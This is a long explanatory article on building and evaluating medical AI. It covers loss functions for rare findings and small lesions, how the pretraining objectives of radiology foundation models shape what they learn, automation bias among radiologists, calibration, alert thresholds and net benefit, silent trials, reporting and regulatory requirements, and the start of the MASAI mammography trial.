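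Copying each positive case 99 times has the same effect on the average loss as giving it a weight of 99, and discarding most of the negatives has a similar effect. Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues tested both methods in *Tipping the Balance* (2026), along with SMOTE, which creates new positives by interpolating between real ones. They retrained models on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, using equal numbers of positives and negatives. None of the methods improved the AUROC, which fell by 0.002 to 0.01. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, rose by 0.029 to 0.080, which is a large increase. In their data on undiagnosed diabetes, which 4% of people had, giving everyone a risk of 4% would produce a Brier score of only 0.038.

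In theory, a team can correct the distortion by dividing the predicted odds by *w*, but this may not be enough. Andersen and colleagues cite simulations by Carriero and colleagues in which standard recalibration did not fully repair models trained on balanced data.

Weighting is still reasonable in some projects. With a prevalence of 1% and batches of 32 patients, 72% of batches contain no positive case, which can make training unstable. Accurate probabilities are also unnecessary if a program only sorts a reading list. Otherwise, plain cross-entropy is the safer default, and the decision threshold can be set to account for the consequences of errors.

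### Focal loss

Focal loss, which computer-vision researchers devised for finding objects in photographs, shrinks the loss for cases the model already gets right:

loss = −(1 − v)^γ ln(v) if y = 1, and −v^γ ln(1 − v) if y = 0

With γ = 2, a common setting, a positive case with a score of 0.9 has a hundredth of its usual loss, while one with a score of 0.1 keeps 81% of it. This suits a detector that examines thousands of small regions in each scan, because nearly all of them are obviously empty and their losses would otherwise dominate the total.

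Focal loss also distorts probabilities, though differently from weighting. The table shows the score that gives the lowest average loss at each level of true risk.

| True risk | Cross-entropy | Weighted, w = 99 | Focal, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 15% |
| 10% | 10% | 92% | 31% |
| 50% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

Another drawback of focal loss is that it puts more emphasis on mislabelled images, because they look like hard cases. This is a problem in datasets such as ChestX-ray14, where many labels are wrong.

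### Dice loss and small lesions

Some models outline a lesion instead of scoring a whole scan, which means giving a score to each voxel (a three-dimensional pixel). Most lesions are so small that a model could mark nothing and still be right about nearly every voxel. The Dice coefficient avoids this problem by measuring the overlap between the predicted and true outlines:

Dice = 2 Σ vᵢyᵢ / (Σ vᵢ + Σ yᵢ)

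The loss is 1 − Dice. The Dice coefficient is 0 for an empty prediction and 1 for a perfect one, however much healthy tissue surrounds the lesion.

But Dice pools all the lesions in a scan. Suppose a patient has one lesion of 10,000 voxels and another of 100. A model that outlines the larger one perfectly and misses the smaller one scores

2 × 10,000 / (10,000 + 10,100) = 0.995

The model has missed the smaller of the two lesions, and finding it would reduce the loss by only 0.005. Improving the outline of the large lesion by 1% would reduce the loss by about as much. If the small lesion is a new metastasis, it could matter more to the patient's treatment than the exact edge of the large one.

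The scores from a model trained on Dice loss are not probabilities either. Suppose a scan shows one definite lesion and a doubtful patch of the same size that turns out to be a lesion in 40% of such scans. Expected cross-entropy is lowest when the model scores the patch 0.4, but expected Dice loss is lowest when it scores the patch 0, so a model trained on Dice alone learns to leave the patch out. The popular segmentation program nnU-Net adds the two losses.

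*blob loss* (2022) proposes calculating the loss separately for each lesion, with the others masked out, and then averaging the results. In the two-lesion example, the model's loss would be 0 for the large lesion and 1 for the small one, an average of 0.5 instead of 0.005. *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) reports that this method raised a combined measure of lesion-level sensitivity and PPV by 5% over ordinary Dice for multiple sclerosis lesions. It also notes that most of the lesions one recent multiple sclerosis model missed were under 10 mm³, the volume of a cube about 2 mm across.

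*Learning to Look Closer* (Bouteille, Jaus and colleagues, 2025) instead divides the image into cells by assigning each voxel to its nearest lesion, then calculates Dice plus cross-entropy within each cell. Models trained this way found more lesions than those trained with the standard nnU-Net loss, with little or no harm to the outlines, but they also produced more false positives in some datasets. *Destructive augmentations for prostate lesion segmentation on heterogeneous biparametric MRI data* (2026) describes a newer variant that also draws cells around the predicted lesions and matches the two sets to discourage false positives.

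Plain Dice suits clinical goals that depend on total volume, such as tracking whether a large tumour is shrinking. If the goal is to find every lesion, developers need to train with a per-lesion loss and test by counting lesions, because a model can miss a lesion and still have a Dice score of 0.995, in testing as in training.

### Diseases outside the list

A model for many findings has one output per finding, and its loss is usually the sum of the separate cross-entropies. A single-finding model has one output, and every training scan without that finding is labelled 0. For a model that detects pulmonary embolism, a scan showing a torn aorta but no clot has the same label as a healthy scan, and training penalises the model for giving it a high score. The model can therefore be correct in reporting no embolism when the patient has a tear that may soon be fatal.

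*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) studied such a tool in a large American health system, where 389 radiologists read 117,063 scans ordered for suspected embolism. When the software detects a clot, it moves the scan to the top of the reading list and displays an orange alert. Otherwise the scan gets a grey indicator and no priority. The scan with the torn aorta would get the grey indicator and might wait longer as scans with clots moved ahead of it.

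Radiologists agreed with 97% of the tool's negative results and 84% of its positive ones. They rejected 30% of its positive results in the first year and 12% by the second, which could mean they had learned when to trust it or had begun to defer to it. Death rates were roughly unchanged after the tool's introduction. The agreement figures cover only embolism, so they don't show whether radiologists examined the rest of the scan less carefully.

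### How radiologists search images with AI marks

Long before AI, radiologists tended to miss a second abnormality after finding a first, an effect known as satisfaction of search. Berbaum, Caldwell and colleagues (2007), in *Does Computer-Aided Diagnosis for Lung Tumors Change Satisfaction of Search*, tested whether computer prompts would help. Sixteen readers examined 57 chest X-rays twice, once with a simulated lung nodule added and once without it. The prompts always correctly marked the added nodule. The area under the ROC curve for detecting the patients' other abnormalities was 0.68 without the nodule and 0.65 with it.

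The size of this effect did not differ significantly from that in an earlier experiment without prompts. The study therefore shows that even a perfect nodule detector did not keep readers from missing other diseases, but not that it made the problem worse. Readers seemed more reluctant to report abnormalities when they had prompts, and Berbaum and colleagues suggest they may have searched less for other diseases.

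More recent experiments measure attention to unmarked areas directly, though mostly with a single target disease. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten British breast screening readers as they examined 60 mammograms without AI and, six weeks later, with it. On the 14 cases where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. They also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often.

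Part of this fall may have occurred because the readers were less willing to recall anyone in the second round. In the 14 cases that the AI had wrongly marked, they also became less likely to recall the woman, and specificity rose from 21% to 39%. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) also reports that the AI's misses were far more common in the test than in ordinary screening, and that the readers had little experience of using AI. But a fall of 32 percentage points is large enough to take seriously.

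Marks on an image can make readers search more of it. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues (2025) showed three radiologists chest X-rays with boxes described as AI output. When a box correctly marked a nodule, the share of the lungs that the radiologists looked at rose by about 10 percentage points, and they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the image. The researchers contrast this with a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues, in which readers with AI support examined less of the breast but were more accurate.

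Matsumoto and colleagues told their readers to assess only the lungs, so the experiment didn't test how boxes affect the detection of a fracture or an enlarged heart. It included 12 X-rays with a nodule but no box. One radiologist's accuracy on these was 17% when boxes were in use and 67% when they were not, while the other two did slightly better with boxes in use. With so few images and readers, the difference between individuals is only suggestive.

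It may help to show readers the computer's marks only after they have searched the image themselves. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes laboratory experiments in which participants missed fewer cancers overall when they searched first, although they missed more of the cancers that the computer had marked correctly (11% against 6%).

### Longer lists

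Another remedy is to train the model on more findings. *Deep learning improves physician accuracy in the comprehensive detection of abnormalities* tested a chest X-ray system covering many kinds of abnormality with 24 physicians. Their sensitivity rose from 75.7% to 85.6%, and their specificity from 84.3% to 87.0%. Training on many findings also teaches a network to tell them apart, since a scan that is negative for one may be positive for another.

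But any list leaves out some findings, and a longer list produces more false alarms. If a model has a specificity of 98% for each of 11 findings and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag about 20% of patients who have none of them. Patients with several diseases at once can also be difficult for AI. Commercial tools tested on 2,040 X-rays from four Danish hospitals were much less reliable on images with four or more findings, according to Health Imaging.

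Common findings also dominate the loss. Suppose a model gives every patient the average risk for each finding. Its cross-entropy is 0.42 for a finding present in 15% of images and 0.008 for one present in 0.1%, so learning to detect the rare finding perfectly would lower the total loss by only about a fiftieth as much as learning to detect the common one perfectly. Developers can give the rare finding more weight without spoiling calibration if they multiply both terms of its loss, not just the term for positives. The loss is then still lowest when the predicted score equals the true risk, and the rare finding has more influence on the parts of the network that all findings share.

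### What pretraining rewards

A foundation model starts with pretraining on a large collection of images, usually without diagnostic labels. The pretraining objective affects which details the network keeps.

**Masked reconstruction.** Software hides part of the image, often 75% of it, and the network predicts the missing pixels. The usual loss is the average squared error over the hidden pixels:

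loss = average of (true brightness − predicted brightness)²

Pretraining a model to fill in hidden squares of an image rewards knowledge of anatomy and texture, and it needs no reports. But a small nodule covers few pixels, and if a hidden square contains the whole nodule, the model can't tell from the rest of the image that it was there. The model minimizes squared error by predicting the average content of such squares, which is almost entirely normal lung.

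**Contrastive matching.** Here the network learns to match each image with its own report. It converts every image and report in a batch into a list of numbers and calculates the similarity s(i, j) between image *i* and report *j*. The loss for image *i* is

loss = −ln [ e^(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates close matches. Developers add the same loss in the other direction, from reports to images. The network benefits from any feature that helps it pick the right report out of the batch, and gets nothing for a feature that radiologists don't describe. Rare findings also contribute little. If one report in 1,000 mentions a finding, about 90% of batches of 100 contain no mention of it. And if two patients have reports that both describe a normal chest, the loss still penalises the network for matching either image to the other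 patient's report.

**Report generation.** The network writes the report one word at a time, and the loss adds up its errors:

loss = −Σₜ ln P(word t | image, earlier words)

If three words of a 60-word report describe a collapsed lung, the other 57 make up most of the loss, and the network can predict many of them from the preceding text. It can therefore learn to write fluent reports before it writes accurate ones. A wrong "no" counts as only one wrong word, although it reverses the diagnosis. Like matching, this objective doesn't reward the network for detecting what reports leave out.

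### Training on reports or on images alone

*Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (Ilse, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared two of the main approaches on up to 3.5 million chest X-rays from the Mayo Clinic, using the same computing time for each. MedImageInsight learned by matching images with reports. RAD-DINO learned from images alone through self-distillation, in which a "student" network receives cropped or partly hidden versions of an image and is trained to reproduce the output of a "teacher" network, a slowly changing average of the student's earlier versions. The researchers also trained a version of MedImageInsight on both reports and labels for the tubes and catheters present.

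They then froze each network and trained a small classifier on top of it. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, roughly the average PPV across all levels of sensitivity. For a random ranking, this area would equal the prevalence.

| Target and prevalence | Reports | Reports and tube labels | Images only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 finding labels | 0.528 | 0.527 | 0.504 |
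| Enlarged lymph nodes (0.35%) | 0.202 | 0.189 | 0.141 |
| Rib fracture (2.3%) | 0.518 | 0.514 | 0.461 |
| Balloon pump in the aorta (0.56%) | 0.836 | 0.845 | 0.856 |
| Mediastinal drain (5.6%) | 0.859 | 0.867 | 0.862 |

Pretraining on reports worked better for disease findings, including some rare ones, so rarity alone doesn't prevent a network from learning a finding when there are millions of reports. The image-only network was better for the balloon pump, which is small, and much better at tracing the path of tubes. For central venous catheters, a measure of the largest gap between the traced and true positions was 26.9 for the image-only network and 48.3 for the one trained on reports.

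Ilse and colleagues attribute this partly to reports, which often omit devices or don't describe where their tips lie. The two networks also differ in design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. But adding tube labels to the report-trained network without changing its design reduced its catheter error from 48.3 to 40.0, which supports the explanation. The labels indicated only whether a tube was present, not where it was.

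The results for findings may overstate the performance of the networks trained on reports, because the test labels also came from Mayo Clinic reports. On VinDr, a public dataset that radiologists labelled from the images, the average was 0.589 for the report-trained network and 0.577 for the image-only one. The public version of RAD-DINO, without the Mayo Clinic data, scored 0.602. The VinDr test had only about 900 images, too few to establish which network was best, but the report-trained network did not show the clear advantage there that it had on the hospital's own labels.

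The same trade-off appeared when the researchers attached each network to a language model and trained the combination to write reports. The networks pretrained on reports did better on a standard set of 14 findings, but the image-only network did better at identifying misplaced tubes. Adding tube labels to the pretraining again narrowed the gap.

### What fine-tuning can change

After pretraining, developers adapt the network to their task with labelled examples. If they freeze it and train only a final layer, that layer can use only the information that the pretrained network retains from each input. If they adjust all the parameters, the network can learn details that pretraining left out, but only those that help predict the new labels.

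Unlabelled features can then vary almost arbitrarily. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision*, trained 101 networks on chest X-rays and on microscope images of tissue. For each image, they listed the other images that each network treated as most similar, then measured how much the lists from two networks overlapped. Pairs of chest X-ray networks trained on labels shared only 6% to 10% of these similar images, even though the two networks in each pair differed only in the random numbers used to start training. Pairs trained by masked reconstruction, self-distillation or contrastive matching shared 41% to 80%. Networks trained on labels also agreed least on the tissue images.

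A likely reason is that 13 labels place few constraints on how a network represents everything else in an X-ray. Two networks trained on those labels could be equally good at detecting the 13 findings but treat a fourteenth quite differently. However, Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues found no significant association between agreement and accuracy on chest X-rays. Nor did any network do significantly better than chance at matching radiologists' judgements of which X-rays were clinically similar.

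Fine-tuning also brings back any problems with the labels. Despite their pretraining, the three ECG foundation models fine-tuned on catheterised patients ranked untested patients worse than chance.

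## Checking a trained model against the clinical goal

Developers stop training a model when its loss on held-back patients stops falling. This test uses the same kind of label as the training did, so it can't show whether the label was a good choice. A hospital needs further checks before it lets the model affect care.

| Check | Mismatch it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Score the model against a second outcome | The label differs from the clinical goal | Errors that both outcomes share |
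| 2. Test it at other sites and in later years | The patients differ from those in the training data | Label errors that occur everywhere |
| 3. Split the results by type and severity of disease, and by demographic group | A good average hides a group the model fails | Groups that nobody recorded |
| 4. Check calibration | The predicted risks are too high or too low | Errors in the labels |
| 5. Choose the threshold from the consequences of errors | The alerts do more harm than good | Harms that nobody counted |
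| 6. Run it silently on live data | Inputs arrive late, incomplete or in a new format | How staff will respond to alerts |

*Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends a similar order for models that help choose heart-rhythm drugs. Developers should test the model on past data, then on data from other places and times, and then silently, with its output hidden from clinicians. They should then show clinicians the output, first in small studies and later in a randomised trial.

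### Scoring against a second outcome

For the first check, developers recalculate the model's accuracy, without retraining it, using a different outcome in place of the label. This outcome should be closer to the clinical goal and come from a different process, so that it doesn't repeat the label's errors. For a pneumonia model trained on radiology reports, CT scans of the same patients would be a better choice than a second set of reports. For a model trained on all biopsy-proven cancers, the second outcome could be cancers that appeared between screens or had reached a late stage.

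Obermeyer and colleagues found the fault in the care-management model by comparing its scores with chronic conditions as well as costs. The ECG models of Schubert and colleagues (2026) also did well on their training label but failed on a second outcome, heart events in untested patients.

The AUROC for the second outcome will often be lower, because outcomes nearer the goal tend to be harder to predict. A more useful check is to divide patients into tenths by score and calculate how often the second outcome occurred in each. If the rate does not rise with the score, or if two groups with the same score have very different rates, the label is probably misleading. Developers with several candidate models should compare them on this outcome too. Suppose two pneumonia models have AUROCs of 0.90 and 0.88 against reports, but 0.74 and 0.81 against CT. The second model is the better choice unless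 very few patients had CT scans.

Treatment can make this check unreliable if the second outcome is survival, because antibiotics may save patients whom a pneumonia model flags. *AI as an intervention* (2025) recommends starting from the patient outcome that matters and justifying every other measure by its relation to that outcome. For the pneumonia model, that would favour an outcome recorded before treatment, such as a CT finding, over survival.

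### Other sites and later years

Internal validation tests a model on patients from the same source as its training data, and external validation uses patients from elsewhere or a later period. Collins, Moons and colleagues write in the *TRIPOD+AI statement* (2024) that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model". A model that works at five hospitals can fail at a sixth, or at the original five a few years later. The most informative test uses recent, consecutive patients from the hospital that plans to use the model.

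*Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* (2023) describes a pilot in the English breast screening programme. The team tested a commercial tool, intended to replace one of the two people who read each mammogram, on images from 26,000 women at two screening centres and on a separate set of 2,054 cases with cancer. Extra cases like these make the estimate of sensitivity more precise. If the true sensitivity is 90%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points with 100 cancers and about 1.3 with 2,054. But the positive predictive value (PPV) has to come from the representative sample of 26,000 women, because the extra cases make cancer look far more common than it is.

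The tool and the human readers flagged different cancers for recall, so replacing a reader with the tool could harm patients even if both have the same sensitivity. This could happen if the tool finds more slow-growing cancers but misses more fast-growing ones. Based on the pilot, the team also recommended testing such tools on unusual cases and deciding how large a difference in sensitivity and specificity is acceptable.

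External validation can't reveal a labelling error that every site makes, or a shortcut, such as chest drains, that works at every hospital.

### Results by disease type and severity

Suppose a model detects a disease in 90 of 100 patients who have it. Of those 100 patients, 80 have advanced disease, and the model detects 78 of them. The other 20 have early disease, and it detects 12. The model's overall sensitivity is 90%, but its sensitivity for early disease is 60%, which is the figure that matters if the tool is meant for early detection.

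Fairness research rarely divides patients this way. In *Algorithmic Fairness Beyond Legally Protected Groups and When Group Labels Are Unknown*, Mahamadou, Gichoya and Trotsyuk (2025) reviewed 73 studies of healthcare AI and found that 90% compared demographic groups, 19% socioeconomic groups and 14% clinical groups, such as patients with different tumour sizes. Only 5% compared scanners, hospital locations or similar features. Their search required the phrase "bias mitigation", which probably favoured papers about race and sex, so these figures may not apply to accuracy studies in general.

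Mahamadou and colleagues also asked 28 people, including patients, clinicians and developers, who might be harmed by three tools under review at Stanford. One tool predicts which repeat laboratory tests are unnecessary, another screens ECGs for a rare heart-muscle disease, and the third predicts readmission to hospital. From the answers, the researchers identified 11 groups at risk, mostly defined by clinical or socioeconomic features. Interviews are an inexpensive way to decide which groups to test, but they can't show that a model fails those groups.

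Developers can group patients by disease severity to examine sensitivity, but not specificity, because specificity is measured in people without the disease. To examine specificity, they can group those people by their other conditions, for example by separating healthy people from those with heart failure.

Sensitivity estimates from small groups are uncertain. If a model finds 12 of 20 early cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 39% to 78%. Developers should report the interval, and may need to collect more early cases before they can say whether the model finds them.

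### Calibration

A model's predictions can be right on average and still lead to bad decisions. Suppose a model predicts a 2% risk of disease for each of 500 patients and an 18% risk for each of another 500, which adds up to 100 expected cases. If 30 people in the low-scoring group and 70 in the high-scoring group have the disease, the total is correct, but the real risks are 6% and 14%. A hospital that acts on predicted risks above 5% would wrongly leave out the whole low-scoring group.

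Collins and colleagues recommend plotting predicted risks against observed frequencies with a smooth curve, which would reveal this error. The test data must contain the disease at its natural frequency, even if the developers balanced the training data.

### Deriving the alert threshold

Once the scores are accurate probabilities, a hospital can work out when to act on them. Let *B* be the benefit of an alert for a person who has the disease, compared with no alert, and let *H* be the harm of an alert for a person who does not. If a patient's probability of disease is *p*, the expected gain from an alert is

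pB − (1 − p)H

This is positive when

p/(1 − p) > H/B

The hospital should therefore act when the odds of disease exceed the harm of a false alert divided by the benefit of a true one. The threshold probability, where the two sides are equal, is

p_t = H/(H + B)

Suppose early treatment gives a sick person 190 extra days of good health on average, and the worry and unnecessary tests from a false alert are as bad for a healthy person as losing 10 days of good health. Then H/B is 10/190, or 1/19, and the threshold is 5%. The 10% threshold that doctors often use with ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, corresponds to a ratio of 1/9.

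The threshold depends on the action as well as the disease. A repeat blood test does little harm, so a 1% risk could justify one, while surgery would need a much higher risk. If treatment doesn't help the people the model identifies, *B* is zero and no predicted risk justifies an alert, however accurate the model is.

### Net benefit

Net benefit uses the same ratio to compare models. With *N* people assessed,

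net benefit = true positives/N − (false positives/N) × p_t/(1 − p_t)

In the first section's example, a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity screened 10,000 people, 100 of whom had the disease. The table compares it with a model that has 70% sensitivity and 98% specificity and with sending everyone for further tests.

| | 90% sensitivity, 90% specificity | 70% sensitivity, 98% specificity | Alert for everyone |
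|---|---|---|---|
| True positives | 90 | 70 | 100 |
| False positives | 990 | 198 | 9,900 |
| Net benefit at a 5% threshold | 0.0038 | 0.0060 | −0.0421 |
| Net benefit at a 2% threshold | 0.0070 | 0.0066 | −0.0102 |

At a 5% threshold, the less sensitive model is better. Its net benefit of 0.0060 is equivalent to finding 60 sick people in 10,000 with no false alerts, compared with 38 for the more sensitive model. The more sensitive model finds 20 more sick people but raises 792 more false alerts. That is about 40 false alerts for each extra sick person found, and a 5% threshold allows at most 19.

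At a 2% threshold, finding one case is worth 49 false alerts, and the more sensitive model does better. Above about 2.5%, the less sensitive model does better. Researchers usually plot net benefit across a range of plausible thresholds, which is called decision curve analysis. In a real analysis, the alerts also change with the threshold, but this table holds them fixed to keep the arithmetic simple.

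### Objections to net benefit

The most common objection to net benefit is that somebody has to set the weights. A patient who dreads surgery may want a higher threshold than a doctor who fears missing a cancer, and the formula doesn't determine which of them is right. This is a real difficulty, but a team still faces it without net benefit. A team that insists on 90% sensitivity has also decided, without saying so, how many false alerts it will accept to find one more case. A decision curve shows whether the disagreement affects which model is better. If everyone involved would choose a threshold between 4% and 10%, the less sensitive model in this example has the higher net benefit whichever threshold they choose.

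For early detection, a more serious problem is that the formula gives every true positive the same benefit. Suppose 40 of the 90 cases that the more sensitive model finds are overdiagnosed, and that treating each of them does only as much harm as a false alert, which is probably an underestimate. The useful detections then fall to 50, the harmful alerts rise to 1,030, and the net benefit at a 5% threshold becomes −0.0004, so by this measure the hospital would do slightly better not to screen. Net benefit calculated against the label "cancer" therefore has the same flaws as the label.

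Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is. If a team tested the same two models on a dataset in which half of the people were sick, the net benefit at a 5% threshold would be 0.447 for the more sensitive model and 0.349 for the other. The team would choose the more sensitive model, even though it is the worse choice for a population in which 1% are sick.

Finally, the formula assumes that every false alert does the same harm and that staff act on every alert. But staff who receive many false alerts may start to ignore the true ones, and a clinic with 100 appointments can't see 1,080 people.

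### Running the model silently

In a silent trial, also called shadow mode, the model scores real patients as they arrive, but nobody treating them sees the scores. *The silent trial* (2022) describes one for a model that predicts obstruction in infants with hydronephrosis, kidney swelling caused by a build-up of urine. The model's AUROC fell from 0.90 in earlier testing to 0.50 on live patients, which is no better than chance.

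The team found that the new infants differed in age and in which kidney was obstructed, and that the image format had changed. After the team dealt with these problems, the AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 in two further silent datasets. The further datasets were important because a team that repairs a model after studying its failures can't use the same patients to show that the repair worked. The recovery also suggests that the target was sound and that the failures came from the changes in patients and images.

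The review of heart-rhythm drugs recommends freezing the model before a silent run, then measuring calibration, results by subgroup, missing data, delays and how often the model is used on patients of a kind it was not built for. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2026) adds tests with difficult inputs, such as scans distorted by metal implants. In the NHS project described in *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (2026), the team used the results of a silent run to configure the software and prepare its safety documents.

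An advantage of testing a model silently, with its alerts hidden from clinicians, is that the alerts can't change the labels. The live sepsis alerts in Wong and colleagues' study could have changed them.

A silent trial, in which the model runs without showing doctors its scores, doesn't solve the problem of selective labels. If the model flags a patient whom doctors don't suspect of having the disease, nobody orders the test that could confirm it, and a correct detection may count as a false alarm. The team should also decide in advance what to do if a score suggests that doctors have missed something urgent.

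A silent trial can take a long time if the disease is rare. At a prevalence of 1%, a hospital that sees 50 eligible patients a day needs about 200 days to collect 100 cases. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) cites a review by Tikhomirov and colleagues that found wide variation in how researchers describe and report silent trials, and no formal guidance on running them. A claim that a model passed a silent trial therefore means little without the number of cases and the outcome the team measured.

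### Reporting guidelines

TRIPOD+AI, one of three guidelines for reporting or judging these checks, is a 27-item checklist for studies of prediction models. In it, Collins and colleagues ask researchers to define the outcome, say how and when they assessed it, and explain why they chose it. Researchers should also state whether they assessed it consistently across sociodemographic groups, who made any subjective judgements, and how the test data differ from the training data. Other items cover the model's intended place in care, the treatments patients received, and the reasons for any threshold.

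TRIPOD+AI concerns reporting, not quality. A team could follow it fully while stating that it predicted cost because cost was the only outcome available.

*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) is a tool for judging the studies themselves. It has 16 questions about how a model was developed and 18 about how it was tested. Assessors consider whether the outcome was appropriate, whether researchers determined it in a similar way for everyone, and whether the interval between the inputs and the outcome made sense. They separately judge whether the outcome matches the intended use, and a reviewer should object at this step if a study uses cost as a measure of illness. The tool also lists calibration, discrimination (how well the model separates people with and without the outcome) and net benefit as examples of measures to evaluate.

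Some of these questions are hard to apply to the models in the earlier sections. One is whether researchers assessed the outcome without knowing the inputs. A radiologist who writes a report has seen the same image that the model receives, so labels from reports fail this test on a strict reading. Another is whether the inputs would be available when the model makes its prediction. An order for antibiotics is available to a sepsis model as soon as a doctor places it, so a model can meet this requirement and still learn mainly from doctors' suspicions of sepsis.

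Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues (2025) published STARD-AI, a reporting guideline for studies of AI's diagnostic accuracy. It builds on STARD. According to *Defining a Multi-Omic, AI-Enabled Stool Screening Paradigm for Colorectal Cancer*, the 2015 version of STARD covers the definitions of the test and the reference standard, their timing, and the flow of patients through the study. A flow diagram should show how many patients never had the reference standard, which makes it especially useful for spotting verification bias. The EQUATOR Network's STARD checklist also includes the test's intended use and clinical role.

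These guidelines help only if researchers follow them, and many published studies lack the necessary detail. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia* (2026) used the older version of PROBAST because many of the studies it reviewed did not report calibration, thresholds or safeguards against leakage. Its reviewers expected a full assessment with the newer version to mostly measure missing information.

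### What regulators require

In the United States, the evidence a manufacturer needs depends on the device's intended use and risks. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the FDA also considers how far a health professional can independently evaluate the output. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. If the older device reached the market without evidence that detecting a lesion helps patients, the newer one usually can too.

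The FDA also sets special controls for particular kinds of moderate-risk device. The Priority Review's *FDA actions, week of November 30, 2026* (2026) lists two final orders, one for software that analyses images from swallowed capsule cameras and one for software that predicts how tissue will respond to ablation. Both formalise classifications made in December 2023. The controls for the capsule software address risks including algorithm failure and false positives.

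The FDA's general guidance on evidence for AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), was still a non-binding draft in July 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal 2027. For generative AI, the FDA has published only a discussion paper. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA paper proposes a benchmark test followed by evidence from real or realistic clinical conditions. That evidence could range from past patient data, through silent use, to a randomised trial.

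The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, requires manufacturers to state a device's intended purpose and support it with a clinical evaluation. Under EU guidance from 2020, software makers should show that the output is linked to the condition, that the software processes its inputs reliably, and that it works for its purpose in the intended patients. The first of these comes close to testing the choice of target, but a proxy can be linked to an illness and still mislead, as cost did. Many medical devices are also treated as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, although its requirements for them do not yet apply.

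The Medical Device Regulation requires a clinical benefit, but its definition of benefit includes outcomes related to diagnosis. In both markets, a manufacturer can therefore often get approval for a detection tool by showing that it finds the disease accurately, without showing that it helps patients live longer or better.

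## Testing early detection in trials: mammography and colonoscopy

Manufacturers can often sell a detection tool without showing that it helps patients, so hospitals need trials to find out whether it does. A randomised trial assigns patients by chance to AI-supported care or usual care, so a later difference between the groups comes from either the AI or luck. What that difference means for patients depends on what the researchers measured.

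### Four endpoints for a screening trial

A trial's endpoint is the outcome it compares. The table lists four endpoints for breast screening, starting with the one furthest from the clinical goal.

| Endpoint | How it could improve without helping patients | Rough number among 53,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | The extra cancers are harmless | 262 in one round |
| Cancers over 20 mm, whenever doctors find them | Treating them while they are smaller works no better | 96 in two years |
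| Interval cancers | Treating them before symptoms works no better | 93 in two years |
| Deaths from breast cancer | Treatment causes as many other deaths as it prevents | 37 a year |

The first three numbers come from the control group of MASAI, a Swedish trial described below. The fourth is calculated from the death rate that Dibden and colleagues found among women invited to screening in England and Wales.

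Deaths are the best endpoint, but a trial of this size can't use them. If AI prevented a tenth of the deaths, the AI group would have about four fewer a year, too few to distinguish from chance. Also, most deaths in the first few years would be from cancers diagnosed before the trial began.

Cancer size and stage are useful endpoints only if researchers count advanced cancers instead of calculating their share of all cancers found. Suppose a programme finds 60 early cancers and 40 advanced ones. If a new tool finds another 20 early cancers that are harmless, the advanced share falls from 40% to 33%, but 40 women still have advanced cancer.

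The rate of interval cancers, which tend to be aggressive, is a reasonable compromise as a trial outcome. Kristina Lång, who led MASAI, told Live Science that it is "a very good surrogate measure of breast cancer mortality". This is plausible, but a fall in interval cancers prevents deaths only if treating those women earlier changes their outcomes.

### How MASAI used the software

MASAI, the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening, assigned 105,934 women at four sites to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The women had their mammograms between April 2021 and December 2022, and the analysis left out 19 of them.

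In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each mammogram scored 10. The company had set the scale so that about a tenth of mammograms would get each score, but only 7.2% got a 10 in the trial.

For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the image before turning on the marks. For roughly the top 1% of scores, they were supposed to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of these women, so they often overruled the software.

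Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to make radiologists more alert when a cancer was likely and less inclined to recall a woman when it was not. The trial therefore tested the scores, the marks and the change in the number of readers together, so it can't show how much each contributed.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
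| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |

Readings fell by 44%, and radiologists found 29% more cancers (95% interval 9% to 51%). The AI group had 83 more recalls and 76 more detected cancers, so nearly all of the additional recalls led to a diagnosis. The positive predictive value of a recall rose from 25.5% to 30.5%.

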